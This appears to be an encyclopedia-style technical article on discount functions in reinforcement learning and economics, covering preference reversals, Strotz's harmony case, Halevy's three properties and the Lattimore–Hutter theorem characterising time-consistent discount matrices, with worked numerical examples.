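# Time-consistent discounting in reinforcement learning

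## Rewards over time and how agents weigh them

Time-consistent discounting concerns agents that have to compare rewards received at different times. Discounting a reward means giving it less weight because it comes later, and the discount function sets the weights. Some discount functions keep an agent's preferred plan the same from one day to the next, but others lead the agent to drop its plan as time passes, even though it has learned nothing new. Economists were the first to encounter this problem, when they studied saving and spending. It also arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, because the definition of such an agent usually includes a discount function.

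### Agent, environment and value

At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history of past actions, observations and rewards. The value of a policy is the sum of the expected rewards under it, each multiplied by its weight. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) use this general setting, where the next reward may depend on the whole history.

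Most of reinforcement learning uses a simpler case, the Markov decision process. Here the environment is always in some state that the agent can see, and the current state and action alone fix the probabilities of what comes next, so the agent has no need to remember how it got there. If each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the same factor γ, between 0 and 1, the best achievable value V(s) from a state s satisfies the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

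V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus γ times the value of the state that action leads to. An agent that knows these values only has to look one step ahead, since the values of the next states already include all later rewards, discounted.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes a small process in which an agent can, at every step, take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move on for no reward. The sixth move in a row earns 1000 and also returns the agent to the start. With discount factor γ, always taking the 4 has a value V that satisfies V = 4 + γV, so V = 4/(1 − γ). If the agent always moves on, the 1000 arrives five steps after the first move and the agent is back at the start one step later,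 so V = γ⁵(1000 + γV), which gives V = 1000γ⁵/(1 − γ⁶). With γ = 0.9, moving on is worth about 1260 and taking the 4 is worth 40, so the agent moves on. With γ = 0.3, moving on is worth about 2.4 and taking the 4 is worth about 5.7, so the agent always takes the 4.

Lamont and colleagues ran an agent in this process for 200 steps at a range of values of the discount parameter γ. At 0.4 and below, the agent took the small reward every time and collected 792 in total. At 0.6 and above, it waited and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it wavered between the two. The agent estimated values by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead, and Lamont and colleagues attributed the wavering to errors in that search. The exact solution switches to waiting at about γ = 0.36, so the search probably undervalued the distant reward at 0.4 as well.

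### Reasons to discount

The simplest reason to discount is to keep the total reward finite. If an agent might run forever, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 both have an infinite total, so their totals cannot be used to rank them. With a constant discount factor γ, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the first policy is therefore worth 100 and the second 200. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives two purposes of discounting, which are to avoid infinite utility and to make the agent favour current rewards.

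Discounting can also represent the risk that the agent will die. Suppose that at each step the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of dying, and that it cares about nothing after its death. Its chance of being alive n steps from now is γⁿ, so it weights a reward n steps away by γⁿ, even if it doesn't otherwise prefer early rewards to late ones. This interpretation requires the risk to be constant and known. An agent unsure of the size of the risk can arrive at hyperbolic weights instead.

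*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" for impatience itself, meaning a preference for immediate utility for its own sake. The paper traces both ideas to the Scottish economist John Rae, who in 1834 listed the uncertainty of life and the excitement of a pleasure within reach among the things that keep people from saving. In an artificial agent, the designer determines how much impatience there is, if any.

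The Bellman equation also gives a practical reason to discount. A learning agent starts with wrong estimates of the values of states and corrects each one using its estimate for the next state. Any error in the next state's estimate is multiplied by the discount factor γ when it carries over. A smaller γ makes old errors fade faster, but it also makes the agent give less weight to future rewards.

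Explicit discounting is optional. Lattimore and Hutter report a proposal by Shane Legg and Hutter to drop it and build its effects into the environment instead. The environment's probabilities can include a risk of death, and its rewards can reflect a preference for early consumption. The sum of rewards must still converge, so the proposal only suits environments whose later rewards dwindle. It also removes the parameter that a designer uses to set how far into the future rewards matter to the agent.

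### Samuelson's discounted utility

The standard model comes from a five-page article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. In the discrete form that Frederick and colleagues give, a person at time t values a stream of consumption c at

U = Σ D(n) × u(c at time t + n), with D(n) = 1/(1 + ρ)ⁿ

where the sum runs over the delays n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, u is the satisfaction that the person gets from consumption in a single period, and ρ is the discount rate. This is the reinforcement learning sum with satisfaction in the place of reward and γ = 1/(1 + ρ). A discount rate of 5 per cent per step corresponds to γ of about 0.952.

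In *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Fievet (2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure utility, and that he turned to choices over time because how a person spreads spending over a period reveals more than how they rank baskets of goods. Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity" and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of discounted utilities. According to Frederick and colleagues, economists adopted the model anyway because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

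Some restrictions of Samuelson's model are easy to lift in reinforcement learning. His utility function u does not depend on what the person consumed yesterday, so someone who prefers pizza to Chinese food prefers it every night. In Lattimore and Hutter's setting, the reward for pizza can depend on the history, so the agent can get sick of it. The restriction that matters here is on the weights. Samuelson's own formula fixes them as powers of a single number. Lattimore and Hutter state his model with an arbitrary weight for each delay, then generalise it further by letting the whole list of weights change as the agent ages.

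### The common discount functions

In the table, k is the step at which the agent evaluates its future and t is the step at which the reward arrives, so t − k is the delay. The last column shows whether a constant reward received at every step forever has a finite value.

| Discount function | Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Depends on | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric (exponential) | γ^(t − k), with 0 < γ < 1 | delay | finite |
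| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), with κ > 0 | delay | infinite |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 if t = k; βγ^(t − k) if t > k, with 0 < β < 1 | delay | finite |
| Power | t^(−p), with p > 1 and steps counted from 1 | date | finite |
| Constant horizon | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | delay | finite |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | date | finite |
| No discounting | 1 | neither | infinite |

Geometric weights shrink by the same proportion at every step, while hyperbolic weights shrink quickly at first and more slowly later. With κ = 1, the first step of delay halves the weight, and the step from a delay of ten to eleven removes a twelfth of what is left. A smaller κ makes the agent more farsighted. Psychologists and economists proposed several hyperbolic forms to fit the choices of people and animals. Frederick and colleagues credit the form in the table to Richard Herrnstein and James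 Mazur. They credit a more flexible form, which adds an exponent to the denominator, to George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. An exponent above 1 makes the sum of the weights finite, which is why Lattimore and Hutter suggest it as a substitute.

Quasi-hyperbolic weights are a convenient approximation to hyperbolic weights. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.45, 0.405 and 0.3645, so they drop sharply between the present step and the next, then decline geometrically. Constant-horizon weights describe a game program that always searches the same number of moves ahead. An agent with a fixed lifetime instead counts every reward fully until a known last step, so its horizon gets shorter as it ages. With power weights, the horizon gets longer as the agent ages. For p = 2, an agent at step 1 gives the next step 25 per cent of the weight of the present one, while at step 100 it gives the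 next step 98 per cent.

### Counting from now or from a fixed start

The third column of the table matters more for what follows than the shapes of the curves. Delay-based discounting weights a reward by how long the agent must still wait for it. Lattimore and Hutter call this "sliding" because the same list of weights moves forward with the agent. Date-based discounting weights a reward by its date, counted from a fixed start, so the weight stays the same no matter when the agent evaluates the reward.

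Any curve can serve in either role. Here are hyperbolic weights with κ = 1, for rewards at steps 0 to 3:

| Agent evaluates at | Delay-based weights | Date-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| step 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 |
| step 1 | past, 1, 1/2, 1/3 | past, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 |
| step 2 | past, past, 1, 1/2 | past, past, 1/3, 1/4 |

A discount matrix is a full table of this kind, with one list of weights for each time of evaluation. Lattimore and Hutter allow any list at any step, so the matrix need not follow either pattern. They do this partly because people seem to plan for longer periods as they grow up, from the next few months as children to retirement as adults.

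Multiplying every weight in a list by the same positive number doesn't change how the agent ranks policies, so only the proportions within the list affect what it does. Geometric discounting is a special case because its delay-based weight γ^(t − k) equals the date-based weight γ^t divided by γ^k, and at any given step k that divisor is the same for all rewards. A geometric agent therefore makes the same choices whether it counts time from now or from the beginning. Samuelson noticed this in the 1937 article and introduced it as a less important point, in a passage that Fievet quotes.

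The Bellman equation is sensitive to the difference. With date-based weights, the value at step k is the weighted reward of step k plus the value at step k + 1, and one-step planning works whatever the curve. Delay-based hyperbolic weights break the chain. From step 0, the rewards of steps 1 and 2 have weights 1/2 and 1/3; from step 1 they have weights 1 and 1/2. To turn the later weights into the earlier ones, the agent would have to multiply the first by 1/2 and the second by 2/3, so no single γ will do. Recent theory still makes use of date-based lists for this kind of generality: *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from geometric weights to date-based sequences that shrink faster than a geometric one. (Power weights shrink more slowly and fall outside that extension.)

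### Ten at step 5 or sixteen at step 8

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 at step 5 or a reward of 16 at step 8, and that it does not have to commit itself until step 5. It discounts hyperbolically by delay, with κ = 1. At step 0 the first reward is worth 10/(1 + 5) = 1.67 and the second 16/(1 + 8) = 1.78, so the agent plans to wait for the 16. Recomputing both values at each later step gives:

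| Agent evaluates at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at step 5 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 16 at step 8 | 1.78 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2.67 | 3.20 | 4.00 |

The two rewards have equal discounted value at step 1. From step 2 onwards the agent prefers the 10, and it takes it at step 5. Its preference changes even though the rewards are the same and it has learned nothing new about them, because the three extra steps reduce the later reward's relative weight more as the rewards get closer. At step 0, the delays are five and eight steps, and the later reward has two thirds of the earlier one's weight. The agent therefore prefers the 16, since two thirds of 16 is more than 10. At step 5, the delays are zero and three steps, and the later reward has only a quarter of the earlier one's weight.

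Geometric weights cannot produce this reversal. At step k, the reward of 10 at step 5 is worth 10γ^(5 − k) and the reward of 16 at step 8 is worth 16γ^(8 − k). The second value divided by the first is 1.6γ³, which does not depend on k. The agent therefore prefers the 16 at every step if γ is above roughly 0.855, and the 10 if γ is below that. With γ = 0.9, the values are 5.90 and 6.89 at step 0, and 10 and 11.66 at step 5. This argument assumes that γ stays constant over time. Frederick and colleagues point out that a person who discounts at one constant rate today and a different constant rate tomorrow can still be inconsistent. An agent with γ = 0.9 at step 0 and γ = 0.8 at step 5 would plan for the 16 but then take the 10, because at step 5 it values the 16 at only 8.19.

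An agent can also use hyperbolic weights counted from a fixed start. The reward of 10 at step 5 then always has weight 1/6, and the reward of 16 at step 8 always has weight 1/9. Their values are 1.67 and 1.78 at both step 0 and step 5, so the agent waits for the 16. Hyperbolic weights therefore cause the reversal only if the agent restarts them at every step. With a fixed start, the agent never abandons a plan, but its choice between the same two options can depend on when they are offered. Offered 10 immediately or 16 three steps later, it takes the 10 if the offer comes at step 0 but waits for the 16 if the offer comes at step 5.

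The same distinction affects how to interpret a well-known finding about people. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but also prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. In the experiments that Frederick and colleagues review, people answer both questions at the same time. Predicting from those answers that a person will switch to the $100 after 30 days requires assuming that people restart their discount function each day. A date-based hyperbolic discounter with κ above 0.1 would give both answers and still choose the $110 on day 30.

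Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed how the reversal affects planning. He considered a person whose weights on rewards depend on delay, and who chooses the best plan for the whole future but is free to choose again later. With most discount functions, there are situations in which that person will revise the plan without having learned anything new. So besides finding the plan with the highest value today, the planner has to consider whether anyone will carry it out. The agent in the example can calculate correctly at step 0 that it would rather have the 16, but it ends up with the 10 because nothing holds it to that choice.

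## Which discount functions keep preferences consistent

The same hyperbolic curve led to a preference reversal when the agent restarted it at every step, but not when the agent counted from a fixed start. Whether an agent keeps its plans therefore depends on how its discount weights at one step relate to those at another. A theorem by Lattimore and Hutter gives the exact relation. A simpler result about single dated payments comes first because it makes the theorem easier to follow and separates time consistency from two similar properties.

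### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, considers a person who ranks dated payments, such as $100 in four weeks and $110 in five, and whose ranking may change from one time of evaluation to another. Let

k: (x, a) ∼ (y, b)

mean that at step k the person is indifferent between a payment of x at date a and a payment of y at date b. Halevy defines three properties, which differ in what moves by h steps while everything else stays put:

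| Property | What moves | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | the payments | k: (x, a) ∼ (y, b) exactly when k: (x, a + h) ∼ (y, b + h) |
| Time consistency | the evaluation | k: (x, a) ∼ (y, b) exactly when k + h: (x, a) ∼ (y, b) |
| Time invariance | both | k: (x, a) ∼ (y, b) exactly when k + h: (x, a + h) ∼ (y, b + h) |

Halevy defines the properties using indifference to keep the definitions short. If the person prefers more money to less and sooner to later, they also apply to strict preferences. Stationarity concerns rankings made at a single moment, so a researcher can test it in one sitting. Time consistency and time invariance both compare the person's rankings at two different times.

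Any two of the properties imply the third. Suppose a person is time invariant and time consistent, and at step k is indifferent between (x, a) and (y, b). By time invariance, the person at step k + h is indifferent between (x, a + h) and (y, b + h). By time consistency, the person is also indifferent between these at step k, which is stationarity. If the person is instead stationary and time consistent, delaying both payments by h and then moving the evaluation forward by h preserves the indifference, which is time invariance. If the person is stationary and time invariant, moving the payments and the evaluation forward by h and then bringing the payments back preserves it, which is time consistency. These moves also work in reverse, which covers the "exactly when" in each condition.

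Each property can also hold without the other two. The agent from the earlier example, with γ = 0.9 at step 0 and γ = 0.8 at step 5, is stationary at both steps because geometric weights treat equal delays equally. It is not time invariant, because at step 0 it would wait three steps for 16 rather than take 10 immediately, but at step 5 it would take the 10. It is also not time consistent, because at step 0 it plans to wait for the 16 but at step 5 it takes the 10. Delay-based hyperbolic discounting is time invariant but neither stationary nor time consistent. Date-based hyperbolic discounting is time consistent but neither stationary nor time invariant. With κ = 1, an agent at step 0 prefers 10 now to 16 at step 3, but prefers 16 at step 8 to 10 at step 5, so it is not stationary. It is not time invariant because at step 5 it would wait three steps for the 16, which it would not do at step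 0.

An agent therefore has all three properties, exactly one, or none. For example, an agent has none if it discounts hyperbolically by delay and its κ rises from 1 to 2 after the first step.

Halevy points out that most of the literature had assumed time invariance without saying so. Under that assumption stationarity and time consistency are equivalent, so a failure of stationarity in a single sitting looked like proof of inconsistency. (He went on to measure the three properties separately in an experiment.)

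### Schwarz's objection

The proof is very short, and Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, suspects that it relies on an unstated assumption. He gives the example of a person who likes an occasional glass of wine but not every day. The person had no wine yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so they prefer to have some today. Because they will have wine in nine days, they prefer to have none in ten days. Delaying both options by ten days has reversed the preference, so stationarity fails. But the person's present and future preferences don't conflict, because when the tenth day comes they will still prefer no wine.

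By Halevy's proposition, a time-consistent person who violates stationarity must also violate time invariance, and formally this person does. Today the person prefers "wine now" to "no wine now", and in ten days the preference is reversed. Schwarz replies that the person's tastes haven't changed. At both times the person wants wine after a dry day and none after a day with wine. The preference counts as changed under Halevy's condition only because the condition compares "wine now" at the two times without including what the person drinks on the surrounding days. Schwarz concludes that Halevy's argument depends on preferences being separable across time, meaning that the ranking of two dated options does not depend on what the person gets at other dates. But Halevy writes in a footnote that "no separability restrictions are imposed on preferences in this paper".

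Both have a point. Halevy's deduction uses no formula for adding up satisfactions, and it is valid for any family of rankings of dated payments. But it is hard to apply to the wine drinker, who has no ranking of "wine on day 10" until somebody specifies day 9. Schwarz mentions one solution, which the economists Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein noted in 1982. It is to treat each dated payment as a whole history with nothing at any other date. This makes the comparison definite, though hardly any real choice fits it. Schwarz's alternative is to define preferences over complete streams that include the past. The wine drinker can then be both time invariant and time consistent without being stationary, so the proposition no longer holds.

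The objection has limited force for agents that maximise a weighted sum of rewards, because the sum is separable in rewards and the rewards themselves can depend on what happened the day before. Suppose wine earns 0.8 after a dry day and 0.2 after a day with wine, and a day without wine earns 0.5. An agent with geometric weights then wants wine today and none on day 10, and it ranks those options the same way at every step. Its preferences are stationary when the options are rewards, which is the case the theorems about discount functions cover, but not when the options are glasses of wine.

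### Strotz's harmony case

Strotz asked which delay-based weights would let a person keep to a plan. His person has a fixed stock to consume between date 0 and date T. At any date τ, the person spreads what is left so as to maximise

∫ λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t) dt

where C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the satisfaction it gives, and λ is the weight for a delay of t − τ. Under the best plan, the person cannot gain by shifting a little consumption from one date to another. The weight of a date times its marginal utility (the satisfaction from slightly more consumption) must therefore be the same at every date. This makes the plan depend on the weights only through their ratios. When the person plans again later, λ has shifted along with the present. The old plan remains the best one only if the shift has left every ratio between future dates as it was, and for that λ has to fall by the same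 proportion in each unit of time:

λ(t) = γ^t

Strotz called this the harmony case. For example, a person deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 must give those years the same relative importance as they will in 1957. Strotz then let satisfaction depend on many economic variables at once, including their past and future values, and again found that the shifted weights must be a positive multiple of the original ones.

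Many later writers took this to mean that consistency requires exponential discounting. Callender (2021) calls the resulting view, that a rational person must discount future utility exponentially, the "Standard Model". Strotz's own model is more permissive. In his example, he might give special weight to champagne on 26 September because the date is a certain distance away or because it is his birthday. The distance enters through λ and the birthday through u, which can vary with the calendar date in any way. A person who has always given birthdays double weight, and always will, can therefore keep to a plan.

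Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, calls the exponential in Strotz's result a "mathematical artefact" because the utility function can cancel it. Let s be the date of consumption and t the date of decision. Strotz's consistent person gives the satisfaction u(c, s) from consumption c the weight e^(−θ(s − t)). Since u may depend on s in any way, it may contain a factor e^(θs), which cancels the discounting between future dates. The remaining factor, e^(θt), multiplies every future date equally and so has no effect on choice. Any other date-based weighting can be absorbed into u in the same way, and so fits Strotz's harmony case.

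Drouhin proves a general condition for consistency for a saver who earns interest and plans consumption in continuous time without uncertainty. Utility may depend on the amount consumed, the date of consumption and the date of decision. The saver is consistent for every interest rate and every starting capital if and only if the decision date affects utility only through a factor that multiplies it equally at all future dates, apart from an added term that consumption cannot affect. For the narrower case of a discount function multiplying a fixed utility function, he credits Burness's *A Note on Consistent Naive Intertemporal Decision Making* (1976). In that case, the discount function must be the product of one factor that depends only on the decision date and another that depends only on the consumption date.

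One of Drouhin's examples gives consumption at age s the weight t/s when the person is age t. At age 20, consumption at 40 has weight 1/2 and consumption at 60 has weight 1/3. At age 40, consumption at 60 has weight 2/3, which is also the ratio of 1/3 to 1/2, so the relative weight of consumption at the two ages has not changed. In terms of the delay n = s − t, the weight is t/(t + n) = 1/(1 + n/t), which is the hyperbolic function with κ = 1/t. At step k, hyperbolic weights counted from step 0 are likewise proportional to hyperbolic weights counted from step k with parameter κ/(1 + κk), so an agent that starts with κ = 1 has κ = 1/2 at the next step, then 1/3, then 1/4. A hyperbolic discounter can thus stay consistent by becoming more patient at this rate, but it is inconsistent if κ stays the same.

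Consistent weights need not decline, either. In another of Drouhin's examples, the weight of a date rises and falls with the season, so the person cares more about consumption in summer than in winter. As long as their view of how much more never changes, they will not want to revise their earlier plans.

### The condition for an arbitrary discount matrix

Lattimore and Hutter ask the same question about reinforcement learning agents, whose environments may behave randomly. In their discount matrix, the entry d(k, t) is the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t, and it can be any number between 0 and 1. They call the matrix time-consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are optimal under one step's weights are also optimal under every other step's weights, for histories that lie ahead of both steps. Since a policy covers every possible history, an agent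 that responds to new information as its policy specifies has not changed its plan.

This definition is demanding because it requires consistency in every environment. A matrix is inconsistent if the evaluations at two steps differ in even one environment. An agent with an inconsistent matrix may still never reverse a preference, if it never encounters a pair of rewards that it would rank differently at different steps.

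Their theorem is that a discount matrix is time-consistent exactly when, for every step k, there is a number α(k) > 0 such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

In words, the weights the agent uses at step k for dates from k on are a positive multiple of the weights it used for those dates at step 1. The weights of earlier dates don't matter, because nothing the agent does at step k can change rewards it has already received. Lattimore and Hutter number the steps from 1, so in the examples that start at step 0, the weights used at step 0 replace d(1, t).

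To see that the condition guarantees consistency, take any policy and let R(t) be the reward that the agent expects at step t if it follows that policy from its present history. The value of the policy at step k is

d(k, k)R(k) + d(k, k + 1)R(k + 1) + … = α(k) × [ d(1, k)R(k) + d(1, k + 1)R(k + 1) + … ]

The bracket is the value of the same future rewards under the step 1 weights. Moving from step 1 to step k therefore multiplies every policy's value by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. The number must be positive because zero would make all policies tie and a negative number would reverse their order. The 2011 version of the theorem allowed α(k) to be any real number, but Lattimore and Hutter's definition of a discount function in that version ruled out zero and negative values by requiring at least one positive weight for the present or a later step.

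The proof in the other direction assumes the matrix is consistent and shows that the condition must hold. In it, the agent faces choices between a reward of r at step t₁ and a reward of 1 at a later step t₂, with no reward at any other step. The agent can commit to either option at step k, where k ≤ t₁.

The first part of the argument shows that the weights of step 1 and step k must be positive at the same dates. Suppose that step 1 gives a positive weight to some date t, step k gives it a weight of zero, and the agent can choose between a reward of 1 at date t and no reward. Under the weights of step 1, only taking the reward is optimal, but under the weights of step k, both choices are optimal. The two sets of optimal policies differ, which contradicts consistency. The same argument works with the two steps exchanged.

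Now suppose that the lists are positive at the same dates but are not multiples of each other. There must then be two dates t₁ and t₂ for which the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one differs between step 1 and step k. Choose r halfway between the two ratios. An agent prefers the later reward of 1 if the ratio of its weights is above r, and the earlier reward of r if the ratio is below it. Since r lies between the two ratios, the agent prefers one reward at step 1 and the other at step k. This again contradicts consistency, so all the ratios have to agree, and the lists are multiples of each other. (If r comes out above 1, dividing both rewards by the same number brings them back into the permitted range without changing the choice.)

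The choice between 10 at step 5 and 16 at step 8 is an instance of this construction. Dividing both rewards by 16 turns it into a choice between 0.625 and 1. With delay-based hyperbolic weights and κ = 1, the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one is 0.667 at step 0 and 0.25 at step 5, and the reward ratio of 0.625 lies between the two:

0.25 < 0.625 < 0.667

The inequality implies that, when the later reward is 16 at step 8, any earlier reward between 4 and 10.67 makes the agent reverse its preference by step 5. If the earlier reward is 3, the agent prefers the 16 throughout, and if it is 11, the agent always prefers the 11.

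In the earlier version of the paper, Lattimore and Hutter proved this direction geometrically. They draw the weights of two dates as an arrow in the plane and choose two rewards that make the agent exactly indifferent at step 1. The reward arrow (r₁, −r₂) is then at right angles to the weight arrow. A consistent agent must also be indifferent at step k, so the weight arrow for step k is at right angles to the same reward arrow. In a plane, the two weight arrows must therefore lie on one line, so one is a multiple of the other. Repeating the argument for overlapping pairs of dates gives the same multiple for all of them. In the running example, the agent at step 0 is indifferent between 10.67 at step 5 and 16 at step 8. At step 5 it values the same rewards at 10.67 and 4, so it is no longer indifferent.

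The theorem rests on several assumptions about the environment and the objective:

- The agent has finitely many actions and observations, which helps to guarantee that an optimal policy exists.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- As t grows, the most that any policy can still expect to collect from step t on, by the weights of any fixed step, shrinks to zero.
- The agent maximises an expected sum of weighted rewards. Risk-sensitive objectives, which respond to more than the average, fall outside the theorem.

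The condition on late rewards always holds if the discount weights have a finite sum. With hyperbolic weights or no discounting, the theorem applies only to environments whose rewards dwindle over time. Without some such restriction, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an undiscounted agent can claim a single prize, whose value grows from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and so on. The agent can always get more by waiting another step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

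The assumption of discrete time appears to matter less. Lattimore and Hutter expect their proof to carry over to continuous time essentially unchanged, and Drouhin's theorem matches theirs for saving and consumption.

### Delay-based weights must be geometric

Strotz's result follows from the theorem in a few lines. Let w(n) be the weight of a reward n steps away, the same at every step of evaluation. An agent at step 1 gives date t the weight w(t − 1), while the same agent at step 0 gave it w(t). Consistency requires a single number α such that

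w(t − 1) = α × w(t) for all t ≥ 1

The weights are therefore geometric. Each is the previous one divided by α, so w(1) = w(0)/α, w(2) = w(0)/α², and in general w(t) = w(0) × γ^t, where γ = 1/α. The derivation also allows γ = 1, which means no discounting, in environments whose rewards shrink fast enough.

Many more discount matrices are consistent if weights need not depend only on delay. Any list of non-negative weights for the dates from step 1 onwards gives a consistent matrix, with α(k) = 1, if the agent uses it unchanged at every later step. Conversely, the theorem shows that every consistent matrix comes from such a list, possibly multiplied by a different positive number at each step. This scaling never affects the agent's choices, so time-consistent discounting is equivalent to date-based discounting.

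### The product rule

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, describe the same boundary with a different equation. Let D(s, t) be the weight at step s of a reward at step t, scaled so that a reward at the moment of evaluation has weight 1. Their product rule is

D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t) for all s ≤ u ≤ t

Suppose that Lattimore and Hutter's condition holds. The scaling makes D(k, k) equal to 1, so α(k) must be 1/D(1, k) and D(k, t) = D(1, t)/D(1, k). Then

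D(s, u) × D(u, t) = [D(1, u)/D(1, s)] × [D(1, t)/D(1, u)] = D(1, t)/D(1, s) = D(s, t)

For the other direction, setting s = 1 and u = k in the product rule gives D(1, t) = D(1, k) × D(k, t), so the list at step k is the list at step 1 multiplied by 1/D(1, k). Both directions divide by D(1, k), so the two conditions are equivalent as long as the agent at step 1 gives every date a positive weight.

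The rule resembles a requirement on exchange rates. Converting a reward at step 2 directly to its value at step 0 must give the same result as converting it first to a value at step 1, at the rate the agent will use then, and then to step 0. For delay-based hyperbolic weights with κ = 1, the direct rate is 1/3, but the rate through step 1 is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At step 0, a reward of 12 at step 2 is worth 4. At step 1, the agent would trade that reward for anything above 6, but at step 0 a reward of 6 at step 1 is worth only 3. The agent at step 1 is therefore willing to make trades that the agent at step 0 regards as losses. If the same hyperbolic weights are always measured from step 0, the rate between steps 1 and 2 is 2/3, and 1/2 × 2/3 equals the direct rate of 1/3.

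Repeated use of the product rule breaks every weight into one-step factors. If γ(k) = D(k, k + 1), then

D(s, t) = γ(s) × γ(s + 1) × … × γ(t − 1)

A consistent agent may thus have a different discount factor for each step of the calendar, as long as the factor it assigns to a step in advance is the one it uses when that step arrives. The agent that had γ = 0.9 at step 0 and γ = 0.8 at step 5 was inconsistent because it applied 0.9 to the interval from step 5 to step 8 when planning at step 0, then applied 0.8 to the same interval at step 5. Suppose that it had instead, from the beginning, assigned 0.9 to every step before step 5 and 0.8 to every step from step 5 onward. At step 0 the 10 would then be worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90, and the 16 would be worth 16 × 0.9⁵ × 0.8³ = 4.84. The agent would plan to take the 10, and at step 5 it would still prefer it, by 10 to 8.19.

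Survival probabilities obey the product rule. If a 20-year-old has a 90 per cent chance of reaching 40, and a 40-year-old has an 80 per cent chance of reaching 60, then the 20-year-old has a 72 per cent chance of reaching 60. Someone who weights future rewards by the chance of being alive to enjoy them is therefore consistent as long as the risk of death is a known function of age, a result that Drouhin attributes to Burness. Geometric weights correspond to the special case in which that risk is constant.

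Ko and Huh combine the product rule with time homogeneity, the condition that D(s, t) = D(s + h, t + h) for every shift h. The weights then depend only on delay, so D(s, s + n) can be written as f(n), and the product rule becomes f(m + n) = f(m) × f(n). In discrete time, this makes f(n) the nth power of f(1), which is geometric discounting with γ = f(1). In continuous time, under mild conditions that rule out wildly irregular f, it gives D(s, t) = e^(−δ(t − s)) for some constant δ. Time homogeneity is Halevy's time invariance applied to weights, and the product rule ensures time consistency. Together they imply exponential discounting, which is also stationary.

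The two conditions have different consequences for computation. If only the product rule holds, the Bellman equation survives with a factor that depends on the date:

V(k, s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ(k) × (expected V of the next state at step k + 1) ]

The agent needs a value for each combination of state s and step k, and its best action in a state may change over time even if the environment does not. Methods that look for one fixed policy for all steps therefore no longer work. If only time homogeneity holds, the recursion fails, and Ko and Huh note that the problem then becomes finding an equilibrium among the agent's successive selves instead of an optimal policy. An agent whose weights satisfy neither condition has both difficulties.

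### Testing the common discount functions

By the theorem, an agent whose weights are all positive is consistent exactly when the ratio of the weight at date t + 1 to the weight at date t is the same at every step k at which the agent evaluates it. The ratio may vary with t. If some weights are zero, consistency also requires them to be zero at the same dates for every k.

| Discount function | Weight of t + 1 divided by weight of t, evaluated at step k | Time-consistent |
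|---|---|---|
| Geometric, 0 < γ < 1 | γ | yes |
| Hyperbolic, by delay | (1 + κ(t − k))/(1 + κ(t − k + 1)) | no |
| Hyperbolic, from a fixed start | (1 + κt)/(1 + κ(t + 1)) | yes |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, 0 < β < 1 | βγ if t = k; γ if t > k | no |
| Power | (t/(t + 1))^p | yes |
| Constant horizon, H of 2 or more | 1 if t − k < H − 1; 0 if t − k = H − 1 | no |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t < m − 1; 0 if t = m − 1 | yes |
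| Chance of being alive | chance of surviving from t to t + 1 | yes |
| No discounting | 1 | yes, if rewards dwindle |
| Geometric with γ = 0 | 0 if t = k; undefined if t > k | no, by the formal definition |

Whether the discount function has a finite sum does not affect the result. The delay-based hyperbolic function has a finite sum when its exponent is above 1, but the ratio in the table is then raised to the same exponent and still depends on k.

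Quasi-hyperbolic weights come closer to passing than the table suggests. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the lists at steps 0 and 1 are as follows:

| Date of reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at step 0 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.3645 | 0.32805 |
| Weight at step 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.3645 |
| Second row divided by first | 2.22 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

From date 2 onwards, multiplying the step 0 list by 1.11 (which is 1/γ) gives the step 1 list. Date 1 is the only exception, because at step 1 it is the present and β no longer applies to it. Two successive evaluations by this agent therefore agree about every choice between rewards that are still in the future at both steps. They can disagree only when one of the rewards has become immediate by the second evaluation. If the agent is offered 6 at step 1 or 10 at step 2, at step 0 it values them at 2.7 and 4.05 and plans to take the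 10. At step 1 it values them at 6 and 4.5 and takes the 6.

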